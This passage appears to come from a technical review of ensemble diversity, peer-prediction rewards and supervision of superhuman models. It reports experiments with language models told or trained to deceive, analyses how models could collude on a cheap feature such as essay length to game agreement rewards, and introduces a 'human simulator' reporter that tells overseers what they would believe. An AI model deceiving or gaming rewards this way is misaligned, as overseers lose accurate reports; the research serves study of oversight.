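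Classifiers that give probabilities fall in between. Developers usually train them with *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Wood and colleagues show that this loss has a label-free spread term if the ensemble takes the geometric mean of its members' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the ensemble takes an ordinary average instead, its loss is still never higher than the members' average loss, but the size of the improvement depends on the labels.

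### Different seeds, different data and a penalty for similarity

The mildest way to make models differ is to change their random starting weights or the order of the training examples. *Bagging* goes a little further by giving each model a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. A random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, also limits the input features each tree can use. These restrictions make the individual trees worse, but the extra variety usually improves the forest overall. None of these methods directly requires the models to differ, so the models may all still learn the same shortcut.

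*Negative correlation learning* adds this requirement to the loss. Liu and Yao introduced it in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999), training all the networks together with a penalty for errors that are correlated. With squared error, network i's loss can take the form

$$L_i = (f_i - y)^2 - \lambda (f_i - \bar f)^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, the networks train independently. At λ = 1, the average of their losses equals the ensemble's squared error, by the identity above. *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* (2003) made this connection, which the original work had not relied on.

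In the example with predictions of 4 and 8, training without the penalty (λ = 0) moves both predictions towards the truth, 5. With λ = 1, training corrects only the average, which is 6, so it lowers both predictions equally until they reach 3 and 7. The ensemble is now exactly right, but the first network's error has grown from 1 to 2. The two networks still differ by 4, so a supervisor who treated disagreement as a warning would wrongly doubt the ensemble's answer.

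*Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) reported that a penalty encouraging diversity gave significant improvements over simple ensembles on several tasks. But the penalty also makes it easier for an ensemble to fit noise in its training data. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (Reeve and Brown, 2018) describes it as regularisation in reverse. Regularisation limits how flexibly a model can fit its data, and encouraging diversity loosens that limit.

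### DivDis: disagreeing about new inputs

The previous methods make models differ on their training data, where the correct answers are known. Two methods from 2022 instead make them differ on new, unlabelled inputs, where the training data may be consistent with more than one answer.

Lee and colleagues' method is called DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". They explain it with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can label all of these correctly by recognising either the animal or the background. The new photographs also include cows on sand and camels on grass, but nobody has labelled them. DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called *heads*, each of which gives its own answer:

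1. Train every head to label the original photographs correctly.
2. At the same time, train the heads so that one head's answers on the new photographs reveal as little as possible about another's.
3. Find the new photographs on which the heads differ most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

If one head has learned to classify images by the animal and the other by the background, they make different predictions for a photograph of a cow on sand. A single label for that photograph can show which head to keep.

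The training loss combines three terms:

$$\sum_i L_{\text{fit}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on labelled data. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the new data, which is zero if they are statistically independent. The third keeps each head's proportion of cows and camels close to an expected proportion p(y), because a head could otherwise reduce the mutual information to zero by labelling every new photograph a cow.

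Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than maximum disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another relies on the same feature. When all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, the animal head and the background head disagree on half the photographs and share no information. Two identical heads share one bit of information, as do two opposite heads, so the loss penalises both pairs equally.

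Independence is the right target only if the features are unrelated in the new data. If 90% of the new photographs still show animals on their usual backgrounds, a perfect animal head and a perfect background head agree on 90% of them and share about 0.53 bits of information. The second term then pushes the heads away from the two rules the developer wants them to learn. If all the new photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, nothing in them distinguishes the two rules.

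Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. In one version, every bird in the labelled data appeared on its usual background. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background the model handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using DivDis's selection step to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ, not from the extra labels used for selection.

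The advantage was smaller in the original version of Waterbirds, where some birds appear on unusual backgrounds in the training data. When the researchers tuned DivDis and a rival method called JTT for worst-group accuracy, JTT scored 86.7% and DivDis scored 85.6%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, JTT led by 81.1% to 55.0%. But this tuning requires someone to label each picture's group as well as its class. When the researchers tuned for average accuracy instead, DivDis led by 81.0% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 55.0% to 40.6% on CelebA.

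DivDis was also tested on Camelyon17, the tumour slides from several hospitals. It was 90.4% accurate on slides from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled slides. A developer using DivDis needs unlabelled data from the new setting, a rough idea of how common each answer is there, and a few labels. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels to choose between two heads.

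### D-BAT: one model after another

Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training), trains separate networks in sequence:

1. Train the first model on the labelled data in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second model to fit the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled data.
3. If the ensemble needs more members, train each one to disagree with those before it.
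4. Average the models' probabilities, or use labels from the new task to choose one.

For a question with two possible answers, 0 and 1, the penalty on each unlabelled input is

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models would differ if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first model has learned the background and gives a cow on sand a 90% probability of being a camel. If the second model does the same, the penalty is 1.71. If it gives "cow" 90%, the penalty is 0.20. The weight of the penalty determines how much accuracy on the labelled data the second model may sacrifice to disagree.

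Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that training a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled data makes it learn the feature that the first ignored. The proof assumes that the unlabelled data contain only new combinations of the features, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. Rosenfeld and Garg also use a critic that disagrees with a model on new data, but they use it to bound the model's error, whereas D-BAT is meant to produce a second model that a developer can use.

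The table gives the percentage accuracy on test data for ordinary training and for the better of two D-BAT models. The researchers chose the better model by its accuracy on validation data, which requires labels. The unlabelled data came from the test setting in the first pair of columns and from somewhere else in the second.

| Task | Ordinary | D-BAT, test setting | Ordinary | D-BAT, other data |
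|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 | 27.1 | 90.1 |
| Digit beside a coat or dress | 52.9 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 89.0 |
| Digit beside a car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.3 | 88.8 |

D-BAT helped most on the first three tasks, which have a deliberate shortcut that predicts every training label. In the third, for example, the digit and the vehicle both match the label during training, but only the vehicle does in the test. When the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks, most of the gain disappeared. On Office-Home, which has no known single shortcut, D-BAT made almost no difference to the best model.

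Unlabelled data from another source can also introduce a new shortcut. If the new photographs come from a different camera, the second model may learn to recognise the camera and use that to copy the first model's rule on the old photographs and reverse it on the new ones. It then satisfies both parts of the loss without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails whenever telling the two sets of data apart is easier than learning another feature.

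Neither method can correct a mistake in the labels, because every model has to fit the labels. If the people who labelled the X-rays all misread the same kind of shadow, models trained to disagree about new patients will still learn that misreading.

### When forced disagreement does harm

If there is only one right answer, a model that disagrees with a correct model must be wrong. Forcing models to disagree should therefore do more harm when they are already accurate. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) with 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four members. They added a term to the training loss that either encouraged or discouraged differences between the members' predictions, and tried four versions of it.

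| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging differences | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 ensembles got worse, 29% showed no significant change |
| Discouraging differences | 56% of 82 ensembles got worse, 40% showed no change | 74% of 149 ensembles did as well or better |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an ordinary ensemble was 71.5% accurate. Accuracy fell to 71.1% when training moderately encouraged the models to differ, and to 70.2% when it strongly encouraged them to. Slightly discouraging differences gave 71.4%.

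Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the many inputs that large networks already classify correctly with high confidence. If four networks each give the right answer a probability of 99%, training can increase their spread only by lowering at least one of these probabilities. Lowering one to 19% reduces the average to 79%, and the other three can't compensate because no probability can exceed 100%. Numerical predictions have no such ceiling, so one that is too high can cancel one that is too low. In line with this explanation, encouraging diversity could still help large networks that predicted numbers.

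Forced disagreement might still be worthwhile if it occurred mainly on inputs that ordinary ensembles get wrong. But Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble had correctly classified most of the test images on which ensembles encouraged to disagree did so the most. This was also true of small networks, but they have more errors and uncertain answers that extra variety can improve.

The same study also looked at networks that differed because of their designs rather than any special training. Among 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, mixing designs helped slightly when the members were equally good. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. Wood and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from theory. They argue that diversity trades off against the quality of the members, so developers shouldn't simply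 maximise it.

There are two good replies to this evidence. First, Abe and colleagues encouraged differences on the labelled training data, while DivDis and D-BAT encourage them on unlabelled data that can separate a shortcut from the intended rule. Abe and colleagues also note that earlier studies reported significant gains for small networks or when extra training data were available. Second, Abe and colleagues measured the quality of the combined prediction, which suffers if one member gets worse. DivDis keeps one head and discards the others, so a bad head does no harm as long as the labels identify a good one.

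Neither reply justifies making every ensemble as diverse as possible. The case for training models to disagree is strongest when the developer suspects that models can fit a particular set of labels using a shortcut, and has new data in which the shortcut fails. It is weak when strong models are already right about most inputs and no such data exist.

### Demanded disagreement is a poor warning

Ordinary training doesn't reward two networks for giving different answers. If they still differ, the training data probably left the answer uncertain enough for the random starting weights to determine it. When training does reward disagreement, the networks may differ because the answer is uncertain or because training pushed them apart.

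Training a model to disagree more can make disagreement a much weaker warning of error. In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 1,000 questions and make 100 errors. Each disagreement flags the first model's answer as a possible error. They disagree on 100 questions, and the first model is wrong on 60 of those, so 60% of the flags mark an error. A developer then trains the second model to disagree more, and it changes its answers to a random fifth of the 900 questions on which the two agreed. The first model was wrong on 40 of those 900, so the change adds 8 flags on wrong answers and 172 on right ones. After training, 68 of the 280 flags, or 24%, mark an error by the first model.

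When the two models disagree, at least one of them must still be wrong. But in most of the new disagreements, the error comes from the second model, whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to below 75%. The rule that the first model is wrong in at least half of all disagreements no longer applies, because it assumes that the models are equally accurate.

Similarly, the disagreement rate between two DivDis heads can't be used to estimate the better head's accuracy. If yes and no are equally common and the heads answer independently, as the loss requires, they disagree on half of the new inputs whether the better head is 95% or 60% accurate.

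Trained disagreement can still help to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five categories of CIFAR-10 images, using the other five as the unlabelled data for D-BAT, then tested them on images from CIFAR-100, a different dataset. Ordinary ensembles often gave their answer a probability above 90%, while D-BAT ensembles mostly gave theirs a probability below 70%. D-BAT was only slightly less accurate on familiar images (91.2% versus 92%). This shows that D-BAT ensembles are less confident about unfamiliar images, but not that their disagreement identifies wrong answers on familiar ones.

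### Language models

The evidence above comes mostly from image classifiers. Lee and colleagues included one text task, in which a classifier judges how two sentences are related. Across this task and two image tasks with a complete shortcut, DivDis beat existing methods by up to 35 percentage points in worst-group accuracy. But a classifier that chooses from a short list of labels is much simpler than a language model that writes its own answers.

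Studies of larger language models have mostly relied on milder changes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* varied the starting weights and the order of the text, and Nogueira and colleagues varied the prompts for code. Neither study measured whether training language models to disagree reduces the errors they share.

Such an experiment would have to record the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats, before and after the training, together with the second model's accuracy. The disagreement rate alone is not enough, because a language model can disagree with another by adding "not" to its answer or by choosing an unlikely alternative, and neither requires different knowledge.

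Developers could apply DivDis to language models by fitting several heads to easy questions that people can answer and training them to differ on hard ones. Choosing among the heads, the last step, would require labels for some of the hard questions. Without those labels, a disagreement would show that two rules fit the easy answers equally well, but not which rule to trust.

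## Rewarding models for agreeing with each other

Rewarding models for agreeing can change their answers, whereas comparing finished answers does not. If training rewards a model whenever its answer matches another model's, the model learns whatever produces matches, and answering correctly is only one way to produce them. Economists and computer scientists first studied this problem with people, because websites and online courses reward reviews and grades that nobody can easily check.

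### Paying for matches

The simplest rule, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) lists as output agreement, gives a model one point whenever its answer matches another model's. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions, their errors are independent, and yes and no are correct equally often. Both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so each earns an average of 0.68 points per question. If both always say yes, each earns 1 point per question, the maximum. Neither then gains by going back to honest answers alone, because it would lose a point each time it said no.

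Rewarding matches can also penalize a model for answering honestly when the other model is honest. Suppose the right answer is yes on 90% of questions. When one model concludes that the answer is no, the other agrees only 38% of the time, because a no is more likely to be wrong than right. The first model would therefore get more reward by saying yes.

The consensus reward in *LLMs as a Jury* nevertheless raised accuracy. Rewarding a model for matching other models' answers is safer if those answers stay fixed, since the model in training can't lead the others to always give the same answer. But a model that copies the others exactly, including their errors, then gets the highest reward, even compared with a model that is always right.

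### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed *peer prediction*, a scoring rule that does not penalize unusual answers. It uses one rater's report to predict a second rater's report, then scores the first rater by how good the prediction was.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and raters like 85% of their experiences with good products and 45% with bad ones. A rater who had a bad experience should expect the next rater to report a good one with probability 54%, so a reward for matching would tempt her to report "good". Under peer prediction, the system calculates the 54% itself if she reports "bad". If she reports "good", it predicts another good report with probability 71%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the second rater's actual report. On average, she gets

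$$0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 = -0.69$$

for honesty, and

$$0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 = -0.75$$

for lying. Honesty wins because a logarithmic score is highest on average when the stated probabilities are correct, and only an honest report leads the system to state the correct ones.

Calculating these probabilities requires knowing how often each kind of product leads to each experience. The rule also doesn't solve the first problem. If every rater always reports "good", each scores ln 0.71, or about −0.34, every time, while the average is about −0.63 when everyone is honest.

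### Subtracting agreement across different questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the reward for always giving the same answer by comparing answers to several questions. In the simplest version of their rule, a model's reward has two parts:

1. It gains a point if its answer to a question matches another model's answer to the same question.
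2. It loses a point if its answer to a second question matches the other model's answer to a third.

The reward is the rate at which two models agree on shared questions minus the rate at which they agree on unrelated ones. Two models that always say yes agree every time in both cases, so their reward is zero. Two honest models with 80% accuracy agree on 68% of shared questions and, if half the answers are yes, on 50% of unrelated ones, so their reward is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

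More generally, if a share q of the right answers are yes and the models' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ on both kinds of question, independent errors give an expected reward of

$$2q(1-q)(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1).$$

This reward is half the covariance that the spectral method uses to estimate accuracy. It rises with accuracy, from 0.18 to 0.24 if one of the models improves from 80% to 90%. But if only 1% of answers are yes, two honest models with 80% accuracy receive just 0.007, which leaves little incentive to look for rare faults. The mirror solution is also a problem here, because two models that both reverse every answer receive the same reward as two honest ones.

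With more than two possible answers, exact matching can again penalize honest answers. Someone who thinks an essay deserves one point out of four might match other graders more often by reporting two. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues therefore count two answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. They prove that no strategy then earns a higher reward than honesty, and that answering without looking at the question earns a lower one. But if "monkey" and "ape" count as a match, a model may gain nothing by telling them apart.

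### When a cheap feature pays more than the truth

These guarantees assume that each model has only one thing to report about a question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that people grading essays can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance, in addition to judging quality. Suppose two models must say whether an essay is good, and both say yes if it is longer than average. If half the essays are longer than average, the models always match on the same essay and match half the time on different ones. Their average reward is the difference, 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, even if length has nothing to do with quality.

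| What both models do | Accuracy | Reward for matching | Reward after subtracting matches on different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say yes | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Answer honestly, independent errors | 80% | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Answer honestly, independent errors | 90% | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Answer honestly, both wrong on 12% of questions | 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Say yes to long essays | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
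| Always answer correctly | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Models must be perfectly accurate to earn as much as they would by reporting length. The fourth row shows that the reward can go wrong even when the models are honest. Two models with 80% accuracy and correlated errors earn slightly more than two with 90% accuracy and independent errors, so training could raise the reward by making the models' mistakes more alike.

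If only one model switches to judging essays by length, it gains nothing, because its answers then match an honest model's no more often than chance. But if the other model already judges a random share of the essays by length, and that share exceeds 26%, the first model also gets more reward by judging on length than by judging honestly. Two models that start with the same slight preference for long essays could therefore strengthen it in each other without planning to collude. Simplicity bias makes this more plausible, since length is easier to learn than quality.

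Gao and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can guarantee against the problem without advance knowledge of how the raters' observations are related. A rule that uses only the answers can't distinguish reports of quality from reports of a worthless feature such as length. The worthless feature could produce whichever pattern of agreement the rule rewards most, and the truth could produce one it rewards less. If judging quality also takes more effort, then under any such rule there are cases in which every rater would be better off reporting the worthless feature.

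It is less clear whether people exploit such rules. According to Gao and colleagues, participants reported truthfully in some experiments but coordinated on uninformative answers in another.

### Checking some answers

A supervisor can break the link between length and reward by comparing some answers with known correct ones. If these checks use the same subtraction as before, an honest model with 80% accuracy earns 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 on a checked essay, while a model that reports length earns nothing on average.

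If the supervisor checks a random share p of the essays and uses the peer reward for the rest, honest models earn 0.18(1 − p) + 0.30p on average, and models that report length earn 0.50(1 − p). Honest models earn more only if p is above 52%. If unchecked answers earn a fixed reward, honest models earn more at any p above zero, provided that honest answers take no extra effort. If the extra effort is equivalent to losing 0.03 points per essay, the supervisor has to check 10% of essays with the fixed reward but 56% with the peer reward.

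Gao and colleagues prove that this ordering holds widely. Under conditions they consider natural, a fixed reward needs no more checks to make honesty the best choice than any peer-prediction rule they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the raters. With the fixed reward, each model's best answer also doesn't depend on what the others do. Their proof doesn't cover how quickly models learn, though. A model learns nothing from a fixed reward on unchecked questions, so training might need many more examples.

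The result is much less favourable to peer rewards than an earlier one by Dasgupta and Ghosh, who showed that even a tiny chance of comparison with a trustworthy rater makes careful, honest work essentially the only stable outcome. But their raters had no shared feature, such as length, on which to base their ratings instead.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to models that write free-form answers. One model's answer, from the *source*, earns a reward for helping a separate model, the *expert*, predict the answer of a third, the *target*. If the source's answer is $A_s$ and the target's is $A_t$, the reward is

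$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

where both probabilities come from the expert. If reading the source's answer doubles the probability that the expert gives to the target's, the source earns log 2. The models take turns as source and target, and the expert never has to say which answer is correct.

The method relies on the idea that someone who understands a problem can often guess how others will get it wrong, while a less informed answer helps little in predicting a better one. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. When beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the group of models and experts is large and representative.

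The proof covers a model that alters or hides its honest answer, but not one that reports a second feature that everyone sees, so the length problem remains. With a perfectly informed expert and balanced yes-or-no questions, two honest models with 80% accuracy would earn an average of 0.10 bits, while two that report length would earn 1 bit.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues tried to repair a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had first made less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They collected answers from four copies of the original Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and used SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller, as the expert. They then used the scores to build 120,000 pairs of answers, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and trained the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring one. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering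 subjects from mathematics to law, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from the same small model or from a judge with 7 billion parameters. But it hardly changed models that had not first learned to deceive, so it recovered existing ability rather than adding to it.

The experiment is also a weak test of what happens under sustained training. Three of the four copies were honest, so honest answers were in the majority. The researchers scored a fixed set of answers and then trained on the pairs, which gave the models little opportunity to converge on a shared feature over many rounds. The recovery in accuracy shows that the models did not collapse into empty agreement. But the study measured accuracy and honesty, not shared errors, so it doesn't show whether the remaining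 errors became more alike. Since the participants were copies of one model, a mistake that all of them made could have helped the expert predict the other answers and earned a high score.

### Can the expert be much weaker?

Qiu and colleagues claim that peer prediction resists deception better when the expert is much weaker than the models it scores. In their main comparison, ordinary judges did worse than random guessing at identifying honest models when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size. The trend also appeared when the participants came from different model families, and with a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback rather than being told to lie.

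They explain the trend by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone and gains little from a witness. A weak juror depends on the witness, and so gains more from an honest one and is harmed more by a deceptive one. The explanation is reasonable, but their other tests only partly support it.

One test measured how well the scores predicted whether individual answers were correct. The models had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation with correctness.

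| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge grading answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better than direct grading with the three smallest models and worse with the three largest. The claim therefore holds as a comparison between the methods, but the best result in the table comes from the largest judge. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label are always low. But a normally distributed score that separated two equal groups perfectly would still reach about 0.8, so a score with a correlation of 0.19 is weak evidence about any single answer. The juror story also doesn't easily explain the negative values. It suggests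 that a capable expert would learn little from the source, but a negative correlation means that better answers tended to score worse.

Peer-prediction scores seem more informative when averaged over a whole subject, at least in some subjects. The correlation between models' average scores in a subject and their accuracy in it was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Larger Llama models, with up to 405 billion parameters, also tended to score higher than smaller ones when a 7-billion-parameter model was the expert. Peer prediction may therefore help to rank models on technical subjects even if it is a poor guide to individual answers.

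Another test varied how many of four Llama participants were deceptive. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when only one of the four deceived, but deceivers scored higher when they made up half the group or more. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four deceived. This supports the claim that weaker experts can do better, although a deceptive majority can outscore honest participants.

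Qiu and colleagues paired one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, so that neither side had a majority. Results did not improve steadily as the gap grew. The figures below are for copies of Qwen2.5-7B, and chance is 50%.

| Expert | Honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% |

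The three smallest experts did best, but the 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than chance, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did nearly as well as the smallest three. Size alone is therefore not a safe way to choose an expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best, but this requires labels again.

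## Whether agreement still indicates truth when every model exceeds human ability

Researchers measure how independent two models are by counting their shared errors on questions with known answers. Few such questions exist for a *superhuman model*, whose answers in some domain are better than those of the people who would check them. A supervisor can still calculate how often two models disagree, and the models' average error rate is at least half that figure. But the supervisor can't count shared errors on the questions that matter, and so can't estimate how often an agreed answer is wrong.

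### Two explanations for the same votes

Suppose three superhuman models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions that nobody else can answer. They all agree on 730 and split two to one on the other 270. Three models that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would produce these numbers on average.

Suppose instead that all three models have learned the same misconception, which reverses their usual answer on 300 of the questions. Each model then answers those 300 wrongly 90% of the time and correctly 10% of the time. On the other 700, each is still right 90% of the time. The expected votes are the same as they were without the misconception.

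| Vote | Questions | Majority right, no shared misconception | Majority right, misconception on 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 730 | 729 | 511 |
| 2–1 | 270 | 243 | 178 |
| Total | 1,000 | 972 | 689 |

In the earlier example of four models that all failed on the same 10% of questions, the shared errors were faintly detectable in the vote counts because the models never disagreed on those questions. Here the models disagree equally often on both kinds of question, so even millions of votes would not distinguish the two explanations. A supervisor who thought the first explanation four times as likely as the second before seeing the votes should still think so afterwards. Labels for easier questions don't help either if the misconception affects only the hard ones.

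### Why better models might converge on the truth

One reason to think an agreed answer is right is that a question has one right answer and usually many wrong ones. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of hard problems, with independent errors. If the answers are yes or no, the models are both right on 25% of problems and both wrong on 25%, so an agreed answer is right only half the time. If the answers are large numbers and each model's errors are spread evenly over 1,000 wrong values, the models give the same wrong answer on only 0.025% of problems, so an agreed answer is right 99.9% of the time.

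Agreement on the result of a long calculation therefore deserves more trust than agreement on a verdict. But real errors scatter much less than this. On questions that mostly had ten options, pairs of models in Kim and colleagues' study chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time when both were wrong. At that rate, the two models in the example would agree on a wrong answer to 10.5% of problems, and an agreed answer would be right about 70% of the time.

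A second argument concerns how models work internally. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, before it produces an answer. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations in different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The shadows stand for training data, and the hypothesis is that models are using the data to recover the reality that produced it.

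To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly. If the two lists have three items in common, the score is 0.3. They averaged this score over all the pictures.

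Language models that predicted text better were also more closely aligned with vision models, although the language models had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. Language models more closely aligned with one vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

Huh and colleagues suggest that every task a model learns rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a model that can do many tasks. Larger models are also more likely to be able to learn whichever representation remains. If this representation is accurate, separately trained superhuman models would agree because they had all found the truth. But a task can rule out a mistaken representation only if the mistake makes the model do worse in training, so there is less reason to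 expect accuracy on questions that training never scores correctly.

The hypothesis also combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that all successful networks represent the world in the same way, which Huh and colleagues call the "Anna Karenina scenario." Their hypothesis adds a second claim, that this shared representation reflects reality. The similarity scores mainly bear on the first claim, but a supervisor who relies on agreement needs the second to be true.

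### Is the convergence real?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can appear more similar even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of values in a representation. Many similarity measures give higher scores by chance when representations are wide and there are few test inputs. The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

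They corrected for both effects in four steps:

1. Shuffle the data so that each picture is paired with the wrong caption, and measure the similarity again.
2. Repeat this many times to learn which scores arise by chance.
3. Set the real score to zero if it is no higher than a typical chance score, and rescale higher scores so that a perfect match still counts as 1.
4. If the real score is the best match over all pairs of layers, use the best match from each shuffle as well.

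After this correction, the convergence mostly disappeared for global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all inputs at once. It remained for shared nearest neighbours. When each input has ten nearest neighbours chosen from 1,000 other inputs, unrelated networks share only 1% of them on average, whatever their width. The distances to shared neighbours did not converge. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another but not on the overall arrangement of the inputs.

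This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating the best match over layers can by itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the global and local measures also compare different things, so their different results need not mean that convergence is only local. Agreement on neighbours is the best-supported finding so far.

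Other critics accept some alignment but question what the models align with. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the statistical model of reality that Huh and colleagues describe is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation, and suggests a more modest reading in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. This reading matters most for supervision, because models that learn from human writing could converge on the world as people describe it, including what people get wrong.

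### Similar representations and wrong answers

Even complete convergence would not guarantee correct answers, because a similarity score is calculated without them. Suppose two models both represent whales as close to sharks and tuna and far from cows. Their neighbours match, and both may conclude that a whale is a fish. Similar representations don't even guarantee agreement. If two networks have identical representations but one network's last step reverses every yes-or-no answer the other gives, their similarity is 1 but they never agree, and if one is 90% accurate, the other is 10% accurate.

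*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a similar gap in language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. Untrained networks with random weights were even more alike than trained ones. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared patterns in language, not to a common model of reality.

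Convergence would also make a second model less useful as a check. Two models that represent the world in nearly the same way may both be right more often, but when one is wrong, the other is more likely to make the same mistake.

### How every model could learn what people believe

Superhuman models could make the same errors because they share training text and objectives. Developers first train language models to predict text, much of it written by people. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model that predicts their writing better will reproduce the misconception more reliably. Developers then often train the model on human judgements of its answers, which can reward the same misconception.

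Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how this could happen even if a model has worked out the truth. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has worked out, such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on simple cases where people know the right answer.

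Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video.

| What happens | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | It is there | "There" | "There" |
| A thief visibly takes it | It is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
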